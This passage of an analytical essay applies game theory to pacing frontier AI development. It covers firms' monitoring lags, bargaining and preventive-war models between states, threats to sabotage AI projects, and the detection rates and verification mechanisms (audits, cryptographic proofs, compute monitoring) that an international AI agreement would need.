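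| Yearly hazard above the threshold | Longest lag at which pacing holds | Lead a cheat would gain at that lag |
|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | None | – |
| 11% | 4 months | 2 months |
| 12% | 8 months | 4 months |
| 15% | 20 months | 10 months |
| 20% | 3.6 years | 1.8 years |
| 30% or more | Any | – |

The critical lag is very sensitive to the hazard. Two developers who privately estimate the hazard at 9% and 15% would disagree about whether an agreement could work, even with excellent monitoring. Evidence about the hazard may therefore matter as much as faster news of a rival's progress.

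In this version of the model, racing is an equilibrium at every lag, even when pacing is also one, because each firm will race if it expects the other to. To keep to a slower pace, developers would need to agree on it as well as be able to detect cheating.

The model probably makes pacing look easier than it is, for two reasons. First, its firms never mistake an innocent rival for a cheat, but real monitoring produces false alarms, and responding to one by racing forever would be disastrous. Second, it assumes that hidden AI systems bring no profits and no danger until their developer deploys them, but developers already use internal systems to speed up research, so a hidden lead could grow by itself.

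The acceptable lag may also shrink over time. In the model of verified restraint in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), growing computing power shortens the time available to respond to a breach, though a developer with a lead has longer because its rival first has to catch up. A monitoring system that is fast enough today may therefore be too slow in two years.

### Does a shared danger restrain anyone?

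Fudenberg and Koh's results depend on greater danger making firms more willing to slow down. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) finds instead that a larger catastrophe does not deter players from racing. In Tan's model, the first to deploy artificial general intelligence (AI that can do everything people can do with their minds) takes nearly the whole prize. A catastrophe would hurt both sides equally, whichever of them caused it, so the harm cancels out when a player compares deploying first with letting its rival deploy.

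Tan disagrees with Fudenberg and Koh mostly about what happens after one side holds back. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will deploy anyway, so waiting does not avert the catastrophe. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, a rival that sees restraint may respond with restraint. Tan's assumption seems more realistic near the end of a race, if the winner would take everything. Tan finds that verification slows the race during development but destabilizes the final stage, when one side could break out and win. An agreement to share the winner's gains could reduce this instability.

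*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* gives a rough idea of how much coordination might achieve. In its illustrative scenario, three racing developers take 18 months to advance AI from automating the work of machine learning engineers to surpassing human scientists in every field. A common rule would stretch this to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 4%. The 75% is an assumption, so these figures are not forecasts.

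In the same model, one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule, because its rivals slow down only partly in response. In the extreme case where every developer publishes its capability findings immediately, they all slow to the coordinated pace without any agreement or threat of punishment. This is because no developer can get ahead when its rivals gain every advance immediately, and each still bears the full danger that its research adds.

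*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* describes a different benefit of transparency, where a firm sees how far its rival has got but doesn't receive the rival's technology. Partial information can still provoke a rival to accelerate, as Ding found for safety warnings, so information about progress is most useful to developers that have already agreed how they will respond to it.

### What would the 2026 proposals require?

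None of these models analyzes the actual proposals to slow down AI in detail. What follows applies their results to the main ones.

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), and the number later rose to almost 1,400. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The statement sets no limit on speed. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed partly because it helps establish "common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". In the models, a developer has much less reason to slow down if it doubts that its rivals are willing to, which suggests that such common knowledge is valuable.

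The signatories want to build on existing work to monitor releases of advanced models. But if rivals see only released models, the lag is the whole time between building a model and releasing it, which could be many months. So the new tools would have to cover models that developers use only internally. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that evaluators working inside the companies could shorten or remove the lag.

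METR's autumn assessment of Anthropic took about twelve weeks from start to publication, so rivals relying on it might have waited up to three months to learn of a change of pace. With the invented numbers above, that delay would be just short enough for rivals to keep to the slower pace at a hazard of 11%. But they would also need similar reports regularly on every important developer.

In June, OpenAI's leaders proposed an international organization with the power to slow the development of advanced AI, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models*. The organization would need to find out which developers were pulling ahead of safety research while it could still intervene. If it could force them to slow down, an agreement to slow down would not have to rely on rivals threatening to race. But it would need that power over every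 developer that could take the lead.

Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29. They committed to safety controls and audits, but the accord does not limit the speed of development and includes no penalties. Auditors can therefore check compliance without measuring anyone's pace. In the model of *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the accord does not slow the race, because without a speed limit each developer gains as much from speeding up as before.

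#### A waiting period between models

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei outlined legislation that would include outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, and government power to block risky training. A developer would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

Evaluators would have to know when a developer had finished a model, whether it was "much stronger" than the last, and whether anyone was already using it for research. They could detect research use within days from records of how staff and automated agents use the model. Deciding whether a model is much stronger takes more judgment, and a developer might train several slightly stronger models to avoid triggering the rule.

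Detection would need to take much less time than the waiting period. Suppose the wait is 75 days. If inspectors discover a violation after a week, they can stop it before the developer has gained much. If rivals learn of it only when the developer releases a model, the developer may have skipped the whole wait. If it built two generations of models in secret, it may have gained 150 days. Legal penalties would make cheating less attractive, but they would have to outweigh a lead that rivals might never close.

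#### A limit measured by perplexity

On November 30, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would raise a limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4. If the probability is always one in two, the perplexity is 2.

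Perplexity would suit verification in some ways. An evaluator with access to a model could probably calculate its perplexity within hours, and the result would reveal little about how the developer built the model. The result would show which developer was ahead, but under a binding limit, a rival that sped up in response could only catch up to the limit.

To prevent cheating, evaluators would have to test each developer's strongest internal model, including models still in training. They would need text the developer had not seen, since a model can score well on text it has memorized. They would also have to make sure the developer was not hiding a better model, which is much harder than running the test. Testing only at the end of training might be too late, because a developer could cross the limit weeks earlier and start using the model.

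On December 4, Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. Kaplan published Anthropic's perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also expected the measure to push developers toward more reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Such training can make a model much better at research or hacking without improving its predictions of ordinary text.

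If Kaplan is right, a perplexity limit would slow progress in text prediction while developers kept racing to make other improvements. Rivals would get prompt, accurate information about text prediction but, as now, would learn about the other improvements only when a developer released a model. The limit could even do harm if rivals took a stable perplexity score as proof that a developer had slowed down.

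Evaluators could reduce this problem by adding secret tests of research, programming and hacking ability, and by tracking how much computing power each developer spends on reinforcement learning. Such tests take longer to run and become outdated as models improve. Developers would also have to agree on how to combine the tests into one limit, and each would have reason to favor the tests on which its models did worst, since a low score would leave it more room under the limit.

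## Does checkable information help rival states bargain?

AI developers can respond to a rival's progress by racing. States can also threaten to attack, which changes what they gain by proving their strength. The main theory comes from international relations, and most of its examples involve armies, territory and nuclear weapons.

The theory starts from the puzzle of why two sides don't settle, when war destroys things they could have shared. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gives the example of two sides dividing $100. Either can start a fight, which costs each side $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is therefore worth $30 on average to each side, and both prefer any split that gives each more than that. Such deals exist whenever states can divide what is at stake and don't like gambling with it. To explain war between rational states,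 a theory must therefore account for why they miss these deals.

### Private information and broken promises

One of the two explanations of war that Fearon finds convincing is that states have private information and reasons to misrepresent it. A state knows more than its rival about its own army and its willingness to fight, and it can get better terms by exaggerating both. In Fearon's model of a crisis, cheap talk leaves the risk of war unchanged, because a state would make whichever announcement brought the best offer, whatever its private information. In July 1914, for example, Russia's foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning had little effect, because German leaders already expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg." Mobilizing troops is more convincing than talking, but it can make war more likely.

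The other explanation is that states can't commit to keeping a deal, which can cause a war even when neither side has secrets. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two states are dividing something worth 1 a year for two years. If they go to war, the winner takes all of it from then on, and each side loses 0.1 by fighting. One state is in decline and would win with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.2 next year.

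If the declining state fights now, it expects 0.7 × 2 − 0.1 = 1.3. If it stays at peace, its rival can give it at most 1 this year. Next year the rival will offer only 0.1, because that is all the declining state could then expect from war. Peace is worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

Both states would prefer to war a deal that gave the declining state 0.7 in each year. The declining state would get 1.4 in total, and its rival would get 0.6 instead of the 0.5 it expects from war. But the rival would have no reason to keep to the deal next year, once it was stronger. If the declining state's chance of winning fell only to 0.5, the rival could keep the peace by offering enough this year.

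Verification directly addresses the problem of private information, but it does much less for commitment problems. The war in this example would still happen even if inspectors confirmed every number. Inspectors can help enforce a promise by detecting a breach early, but only if someone is able and willing to respond.

Some concessions also make the commitment problem worse. Before the Winter War of 1939, Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some small islands, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to press for more. A state might refuse to hand over advanced AI chips for the same reason.

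### One offer in a crisis

Slantchev and Tarar use a simple model in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* to show how private information causes war. Two states dispute something worth 1. State 1 makes a single offer, and State 2 either accepts it or fights. Only State 2 knows whether it is strong or weak.

As an invented example, suppose that State 2 would win a war with probability 0.7 if strong and 0.3 if weak, and that war costs each side 0.1. A strong State 2 then expects 0.6 from war and a weak one expects 0.2, and each type accepts any offer at least that good. State 1 therefore has two offers worth considering, 0.2 and 0.6.

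| State 1's offer | If State 2 is weak | If State 2 is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | State 2 accepts and State 1 keeps 0.8 | War, worth 0.2 to State 1 |
| 0.6 | State 2 accepts and State 1 keeps 0.4 | State 2 accepts and State 1 keeps 0.4 |

If State 1 thinks that State 2 is strong with probability q, the low offer is worth 0.8 − 0.6q to it on average. This is more than 0.4 when q is below two-thirds, so State 1 will risk war unless it is at least two-thirds sure that State 2 is strong. If q is 50%, State 1 makes the low offer, and war follows half the time.

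This threshold equals the difference between State 2's two chances of winning, divided by the sum of that difference and both sides' war costs. Here it is 0.4/0.6, or about 67%. If war cost each side only 0.05, the threshold would be 0.4/0.5, so State 1 would take the risk as long as it was less than 80% sure that State 2 was strong. Anything that lowers the costs of war, such as replacing soldiers with machines, could raise the threshold in this way.

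Now suppose that a strong State 2 can prove its strength. If it does, State 1 will offer it 0.6, and there will be no war. Avoiding war leaves the two sides 0.2 better off in total, but State 1 gets all of that gain, because the strong state already expected 0.6 from fighting. The strong state gains nothing from the proof, so it won't reveal its strength if doing so would harm it even slightly.

Unraveling may not start because State 1, like the monopolist in the earlier pricing example, uses the proof to work out the least it can offer.

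The result changes if the strong state keeps half the gain from peace. It then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, so it reveals its strength if it loses less than 0.1 from the exposure. State 1 also benefits, getting 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it expects from war with a strong opponent. In general, a strong state that would otherwise have to fight reveals its strength if it loses less from the exposure than its share of the gain from peace. Even if it kept the whole gain, it would not reveal its strength if it lost more than 0.2 from the exposure.

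But once State 1 has seen the proof, it would like to go back to offering 0.6. A strong State 2 can count on 0.7 only if something binds State 1 to that split or State 2 has enough bargaining power to insist on it. So proof may not prevent a war unless the states also solve part of the commitment problem.

### When inspectors also see a weak point

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) adapts this crisis to show why revealing strength can harm a state. In this version, State 2 also has a weak point in one of two places. State 1 thinks both places are equally likely and would lose more from a mistaken attack than it would gain from a successful one, so it doesn't attack on a guess. But inspectors who confirm that State 2 is strong will also learn where the weak point is.

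Suppose that an attack on the weak point would reduce State 2's payoff by 0.15. Even if a strong State 2 could keep half the gain from peace, letting the inspectors in would leave it with 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. That is less than the 0.6 it expects from war, so it keeps them out. If State 1 thinks State 2 is unlikely to be strong, it makes the low offer and the strong state fights, although both states would have preferred a settlement that left the weak point alone.

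An earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2022), *Commitment games with conditional information revelation*, shows that the problem disappears if State 2 can prove its strength without exposing anything else. But if State 1 makes a single offer, a strong State 2 only breaks even by proving its strength, so even a small inspection fee could bring the problem back. Another possible remedy is conditional disclosure, in which State 2 admits inspectors only if State 1 has bound itself to make a fair offer and leave the weak point alone.

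Japan faced a similar problem before its war with Russia in 1904. As Fearon describes, Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while the Japanese chief of staff put Japan's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its own army had improved. It could not convince the Russians just by saying so, and explaining how it planned to win would have made the plan less likely to work.

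### What would a state give away by proving its AI is strong?

These models are about war in general, and what follows applies them to AI. Proving an AI capability can expose at least three kinds of weakness.

Some methods of verification may reveal more than the fact they are meant to prove. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that AI agents could face this problem if they had to share their source code or all the parameters of a neural network to prove one fact about themselves. A state that gave inspectors that much access to its best model might also give them the means to copy it or find its flaws.

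Proving a capability can also show a rival what the target is. Suppose a state claims that its AI can shut down a rival's power grid. The most convincing evidence would be the vulnerability the AI found, but the rival would then repair it. The state could publish a cryptographic hash of its findings, as Anthropic did with software flaws, but the hash would not show that the attack worked until the state revealed the details.

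Inspectors may learn where the important data centers are and how they get their power and cooling, which would be very useful to anyone planning an attack. Satellites can probably find most large sites, but they can't easily show which one is training the most important model.

Some tests reveal much less. A rival could set new problems in mathematics or programming and check the answers without seeing how the AI found them. The results would be good evidence of the AI's general ability, but weaker evidence of who would win a war.

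States might accept a lot of exposure from inspections to avoid a nuclear war, because they would gain so much from peace. They would gain less from settling a smaller conflict, such as a series of cyberattacks, so inspections may be hardest to arrange for the kinds of conflict that states are most willing to risk.

AI could also worsen the commitment problem. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* is about war between people and AI systems, but its points that AI capabilities are hard to measure and can increase suddenly also apply to states. A forum post, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, applies Fearon's theory to states racing toward superintelligence. It concludes that the risk of pre-emptive war is significant and that commitment problems contribute more to it than private information does. This is plausible if the leader's advantage grows quickly. In the two-year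 example, war depended on how far the declining state's chances would fall, and better information about its present strength would not have helped.

### Can it be safer not to know?

Inspections can have another unwelcome effect. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, Baliga and Sjöström (2008) model a big power that may attack a small one, which may try to acquire advanced weapons. Some types of big power are opportunists, which would attack an unarmed state but not one they thought was probably armed. In the model, inspectors never make mistakes, and inspections cost very little.

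If the big power always knows whether the small one is armed, being unarmed is dangerous, so the small power tries to arm. If the big power doesn't know, its doubt gives the small power some protection, and the small power has less reason to arm. Baliga and Sjöström call this protection "deterrence by doubt."

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how inspections can lead more states to arm. Suppose 60% of small states will arm whatever happens, and opportunists attack only if they think the chance that a state is armed is below 50%. Without inspections, opportunists put that chance at 60% or higher, so nobody attacks and the other 40% of small states can safely stay unarmed. With perfect inspections, a state known to be unarmed has a 40% chance of facing an opportunist and would lose 10 if attacked, so its expected loss is 4. If weapons cost 3, every small state arms.

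In Baliga and Sjöström's model, armed states may not reveal their weapons, even though an unraveling argument would predict that they do so to deter attack. The big power worries that some small states would share their weapons with terrorists, and a state that showed its weapons might look like one of these and provoke an attack.

Ambiguity benefits every type of big power only when the cost of weapons is intermediate. If weapons are so expensive that the small power would not try to get them even without ambiguity, the big power gains nothing from it. If they are very cheap, the small power will probably try to arm anyway, and opportunists would rather know whether it has succeeded. Ambiguity can also harm the small power, because some opportunists attack without realizing that it is armed.

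In AI, deterrence by doubt matters most for states that could build or steal a dangerous system but would rather not pay for it. Proof that such a state had no dangerous system might push it into starting a program. This intermediate group may be fairly small, because most small states can't afford to train a frontier model and almost any state can download a model whose weights are public.

### Suspicion of a hidden program

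Ambiguity is much more dangerous when a state fears what its rival may soon have. In *Known Unknowns* (2014), Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro study states that can invest in new military power. The threat of preventive war deters investments that rivals can see. When rivals can't see them, a state may be tempted to invest secretly, and its rivals may attack on suspicion alone.

According to Baliga and Sjöström, Iraq no longer had weapons of mass destruction, but Saddam Hussein refused to remove all doubt about this because he thought his enemies would be more likely to attack if they were sure. But the United States and its allies invaded in 2003, partly because they believed that he had such weapons.

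The harm from exposure can make this kind of mistake more likely. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a state thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival has a secret AI project. The state would eventually lose 10 from a real project. It loses 2 by attempting sabotage, which stops a real project half the time. The state expects sabotage to save it 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5, which is more than 2, so it attacks. It would hold back if it thought the chance of a project was below 40%.

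A rival with no such project could prevent this by inviting inspectors. But if sabotage would lower the rival's payoff by 3 and an inspection would expose secrets worth 4, it will refuse, and the state may attack a project that does not exist. If the inspection would expose secrets worth only 2, an innocent rival would let the inspectors in, so refusal would be strong evidence of guilt. The innocent rival gains from proof here because it avoids an attack, whereas the strong state in the single-offer crisis got only its war payoff.

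### Threats to sabotage AI projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that states could deter one another from trying to dominate the world with AI by threatening to sabotage such attempts. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The sabotage could range from cyberattacks on a training run to physical attacks on data centers.

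Fearon's theory helps explain the proposal's appeal. A state that is about to become much stronger can't convincingly promise not to exploit its strength. Its rivals may therefore try to stop it from gaining that strength, and sabotage would harm them less than war would. But for the same reason, states may also resort to sabotage on weaker evidence. In the last example, if sabotage cost 1 instead of 2, a 20% suspicion would be enough to justify it.

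The threat of sabotage deters a state only if the state expects sabotage when its project becomes too advanced and expects to be left alone otherwise. A state that expects sabotage whatever it does has little reason to hold back. Rivals therefore need to know how advanced each project is. Critics of the proposal have doubted that states could see this clearly enough, or agree on how advanced is too advanced.

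Inspections could reduce this uncertainty, but they could also help a saboteur. Suppose inspectors clear a state today but learn where its data centers are, and this raises the success rate of later sabotage from 50% to 90%. If the other payoffs stay the same, the level of suspicion needed to justify an attack would fall from 40% to about 22%. The state would be safer this year, but its rivals could attack on weaker evidence the next time they became suspicious.

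Karl Mueller's chapter in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways states might avoid such attacks. A state can make attacks less likely to succeed by hardening, hiding or backing up its AI facilities. It can threaten to retaliate. It can also make attacks less attractive by being more transparent or sharing its technology.

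These approaches can work against each other. Hiding a data center to protect it makes rivals more suspicious, but the transparency that reassures them may also show them where to strike. Hardening facilities also weakens the deterrence that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want, because a state has less to fear from sabotage that would probably fail. Covert attacks are difficult to retaliate against, since a failed training run might result from sabotage or an ordinary fault.

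Sharing technology addresses the commitment problem most directly. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving away some sources of its new strength if this removes its rival's reason to attack. An AI leader could, for example, give its rivals access to its models. But it would probably have to share enough to limit its future advantage, and it may not be willing to share that much.

How much states would risk to stop a rival depends on what they think the rival could do with advanced AI. Fearon argues in the same collection that such AI is unlikely to let a state safely disarm a nuclear power, partly because nobody could realistically test such an attack and the defender could use decoys and other countermeasures. If so, losing the race would be less disastrous than many people fear, and states would have less reason to sabotage the winner. But Mueller points out that leaders act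 on what they believe. A state might launch a preventive attack because it feared a disarming strike that was technically impossible.

The contributors disagree about whether a faster race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the main danger is a long period of uncertainty about what rivals can do, so faster and more open development might make the world more stable. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it encourages companies and states to cut corners on safety and security. In the two-year example, a sudden change in power caused a war even though both states knew everything. This suggests that Kreps's argument depends on AI progress being gradual enough, or widely enough shared, that no state expects its position to collapse.

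Outside checks are also difficult because the civilian and military uses of AI overlap so much. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe warn in the collection that monitoring AI would intrude on both military and economic secrets. Inspections would make the sabotage threat less dangerous only if inspectors could confirm that a project was below an agreed limit without learning how the AI worked or how to attack it.

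## How much verification does an AI agreement between states need?

If two states agreed to limit their most advanced AI, each would worry that the other was cheating. Inspectors probably couldn't catch every violation, and they might learn dangerous secrets if they tried. How many violations they need to catch depends mostly on how much a state would gain by cheating successfully.

### How likely must detection be?

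A standard calculation from the theory of deterrence gives the minimum. Let R be what a state gets if both comply, and T what it gets if it cheats undetected while its rival complies. If it is caught, its rival abandons the agreement, both race, and each gets P. When inspectors catch a cheat with probability d, cheating is worth (1 − d)T + dP on average. Complying is at least as good when

d ≥ (T − R) / (T − P).

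Suppose, with invented numbers, that R is 3, T is 5 and P is 1. Inspectors then have to catch at least 50% of cheats. If cheating also raises the risk of a catastrophe that would hurt both states, and this lowers T to 3.2, inspectors have to catch only 0.2/2.2, or about 9%.

False alarms raise the share of cheats that inspectors must catch, because they make compliance less rewarding. If inspectors wrongly accuse a compliant state 10% of the time, complying is worth only 2.8, and inspectors must catch 55% of cheats in the first case and 18% in the second. False alarms can also end an agreement that both states are keeping. If each state had a 10% chance of being falsely accused every year, such an agreement would have only a 35% chance of lasting five years. States would therefore want a way to investigate an alarm before acting on it.

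The timing of detection matters too, as it does between rival firms. If inspectors found the cheating so late that a caught cheat still got 2 instead of 1, they would have to catch 67% of cheats in the first case. If a caught cheat still got more than 3, even certain detection would not deter cheating. Penalties lower the detection rate needed. If sanctions reduced a caught cheat's payoff to −1, catching a third of cheats would be enough.

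### Is the race a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma?

Researchers disagree about how tempting it would be to cheat. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, models two countries that each choose a baseline pace or a faster one that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets a payoff of A, and the other gets B. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to come first. If only one accelerates, the slower country comes first with probability x, which is less than half. If either accelerates, both lose c, which represents dangers such as misuse, war and loss of control over the AI.

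By accelerating alone, a country improves its chance of coming first, which is worth

g = (0.5 − x)(A − B).

If g is greater than c, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, regardless of what the other does, although both would prefer that neither accelerated. If g is less than c, each country wants to hold back as long as the other does, but wants to accelerate if it expects the other to.

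Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, call this second situation a trust dilemma, and argue that a race to superintelligence would be one. They start from the assumption behind the case for racing, that the first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage. If so, its rivals would have a strong reason to attack the project before it was finished. Losing control of such a powerful system would be disastrous, and even a system that stayed under control would give a few people enough power to overturn democracy at home. They conclude that both states should prefer mutual restraint to a race, so verification "could be far from perfect". Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, also argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each state.

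RAND's model allows for both views, depending on how c compares with g. The table extends the model to show how much verification each view implies, using invented numbers (A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.25, which give g = 2). In the prisoner's dilemma, inspectors must catch a share 1 − c/g of cheats. In the trust dilemma, each state must believe that the probability of its rival complying is at least g/c.

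| Shared cost of acceleration (c) | Situation | Detection needed to deter cheating | Confidence needed in the rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Prisoner's dilemma | 75% | Confidence alone is not enough |
| 1 | Prisoner's dilemma | 50% | Confidence alone is not enough |
| 1.8 | Prisoner's dilemma | 10% | Confidence alone is not enough |
| 2.5 | Trust dilemma | None | 80% |
| 4 | Trust dilemma | None | 50% |
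| 10 | Trust dilemma | None | 20% |

A trust dilemma can still require good verification. When c is 2.5, neither state would cheat a rival it fully trusted, but each must be at least 80% sure that the other will hold back before it does the same. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that restraint makes sense for a state only if it is confident enough that its rival is constrained too.

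Inspections can give a state confidence that its rival is complying. Suppose the state starts out 60% sure, and inspectors would catch a cheat half the time. If they find nothing, its confidence rises to 75%. A second clean inspection raises it to 86%, provided that inspection also had a 50% chance of catching a cheat, independent of the first. Katzke and Futerman suggest that verification may mainly be needed to establish this initial trust, which would then grow as each state saw the other keep the agreement.

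In Katzke and Futerman's numerical example, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than an 11% chance that its rival will. Mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and a mutual race is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. But in the example, being left behind is only slightly worse than a mutual race, and Katzke and Futerman also assume that states see being at an adversary's mercy as the worst possible outcome. If being left behind were worth −7 instead of 0, each state would need to be at least 50% sure that its rival would hold back. Katzke and Futerman could reply that a race is almost as bad as being left behind, because a state might lose the race or lose control of its AI.

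The disagreement is therefore mainly about how dangerous acceleration is, which inspectors can't settle by counting chips. RAND's model assumes that both countries estimate the danger in the same way. If one country put c at 1 and the other at 4, the first would cheat unless something deterred it, and the second would know this. As in Fudenberg and Koh's models of rival firms, evidence about the danger may matter as much as better monitoring.

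RAND also models a race with many rounds, any of which could bring AGI. The threat of future retaliation can then deter cheating, but only if states can detect the cheating. The threat also weakens as AGI gets closer, because there is less time to retaliate. Slower development may bring other benefits in the meantime, such as higher returns on ordinary AI products. If g is 2, c is 1 and both countries commit to one pace until AGI arrives, these benefits must be worth at least 0.11 a round when AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in each round, and at least 1 when the chance is 50%. An agreement that works while AGI seems far away may therefore need much stronger verification later.

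### When inspections reveal too much

Arms control is rare, even though arms races waste money and can lead to war. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman blame a tradeoff between transparency and security, as Katzke and Futerman explain. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but not so much that their findings would help an attacker. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions. In the earlier crisis example, the strong state that kept inspectors away from its weak point faced a similar problem.

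With the payoffs from the detection formula, the agreement is worth 3 to a state and a race is worth 1, so the state will accept a loss of up to 2 to keep the agreement. Suppose, for simplicity, that inspections reveal secrets and so lower the state's payoff by 0.05 for each percentage point of cheats that inspectors can catch. The state will then tolerate inspections that catch up to 40% of cheats. If deterrence requires catching 50%, no inspection is both strong enough and acceptable.

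Either of two changes would solve this problem. First, the shared danger could lower T to 3.2. Deterrence would then require catching only 9% of cheats, and any detection rate between 9% and 40% would work. Second, inspectors could find methods that reveal half as much information. States would then tolerate inspections that catch up to 80% of cheats, so any rate between 50% and 80% would work. A 10% false alarm rate would narrow that second range to between 55% and 72%.

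According to Vaynman and Tristan Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), the tradeoff is worst for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and that are deeply integrated into both the armed forces and the economy. Inspectors have to look closely to tell the uses apart, and they see a lot of other things in the process. Katzke and Futerman accept that this makes arms control for AI in general unlikely to succeed. They are more hopeful about limits on superintelligence, because a project to build it would need the largest data centers, which a state could keep separate from the computers that run its military AI.

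They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training across many sites or to train with much less computing power. The claim that a superintelligence project would be easy to recognize is also doubtful, because leading companies build general-purpose models, and the next commercial model may also be the next step toward superintelligence. Inspectors might see that a training run was very large but be unable to tell what it was for.

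States have sometimes responded to this tradeoff by limiting only what they could check. War on the Rocks cites the 1963 test-ban treaty, which left out underground nuclear tests because verifying a ban on them would have required intrusive inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union continued testing underground. An AI agreement that covered only large data centers might push research into forms that inspectors couldn't see.

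### Can technology make inspections less revealing?

In November 2026 the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, by twelve researchers from China and the West (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. It describes three complementary approaches, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure, with mechanisms that vary in maturity.

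#### Oversight

Oversight relies on people to inspect records, interview staff and test models. They might check that a developer tested a model before releasing it, or stayed within a limit on training. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists audits and whistleblower protection among the options, and warns that developers' own reports can't replace outside checks. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that auditors examine whole organizations, including their security and internal use of AI. It also proposes standard levels of assurance, so that readers know what an audit can and can't establish.

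Oversight is the most mature approach, as METR's work inside Anthropic shows. But Anthropic invited METR in, and no one has shown that Chinese inspectors could work inside an American AI company, or American inspectors inside a Chinese one. Oversight also protects secrets the least, because inspectors remember what they see. A neutral inspectorate that reported only whether each state was complying would expose fewer secrets, but both states would have to trust it.

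Inspectors can visit only the sites they know about. Whistleblowers might reveal a secret site, which no device in a declared data center could do. They would probably be much less likely to come forward in an authoritarian state, so whistleblowing might not protect both sides of an agreement equally.

#### Proof

Cryptography can reduce the need to trust inspectors. Lawfare describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on private data and prove to another that the result is correct, without revealing the data. For example, a developer could prove that a particular model scored below an agreed limit on a hacking test. The rival state would learn the score but not the model's weights.

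This approach has attracted interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong, a Tsinghua University scholar, proposes that AI systems produce tamper-evident records of which model ran, what tools it used and what it did. Dong notes that cryptography can already prove that something happened without revealing anything about the model's weights or data.

The mathematics is well developed, but using it on large models still takes a lot of computation, as Anthropic's prototype showed. That might be acceptable for an occasional test, but not for everything a data center does. A proof also covers only the computation that a developer chooses to prove. It can't show that the developer has no stronger model elsewhere, or that the hacking test measures real danger.

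#### Infrastructure

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which favors a halt to dangerous AI development, says in its *Summary* (2026) of possible mechanisms that states need to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them, and what the resulting AI systems can do. Devices in data centers could check what the chips are doing.

*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes attaching taps to the network of a developer's AI servers. An auditing environment would analyze the traffic and disclose only what the parties had agreed to. The design does not need chips that both sides trust, which is a big advantage because neither the United States nor China is likely to trust chips that the other designed.

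An important claim to check would be that a data center is only running existing models, not training new ones. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* examines what it would take to be confident that such checks would slow training substantially. The operator might have to account for more than 95% of the computation or wipe the computers' memory every few minutes, or inspectors could recompute the outputs to leave almost no room for hidden data. The author knew of no prototype that had reached any of these thresholds.

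*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, 2025) surveys six layers of verification, including security features in chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and mechanisms that rely on people. Many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. Baker thinks states need significant research progress before they can confidently verify rules on large-scale AI.

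Several weak layers of verification could together form a strong system. If each of six layers independently caught 20% of cheats, together they would catch 74%. But if each also had a 2% false-alarm rate, the combined rate would be 11%. Real layers would also share some weaknesses. If a state hid its chips, for example, four or five of the layers might fail at once.

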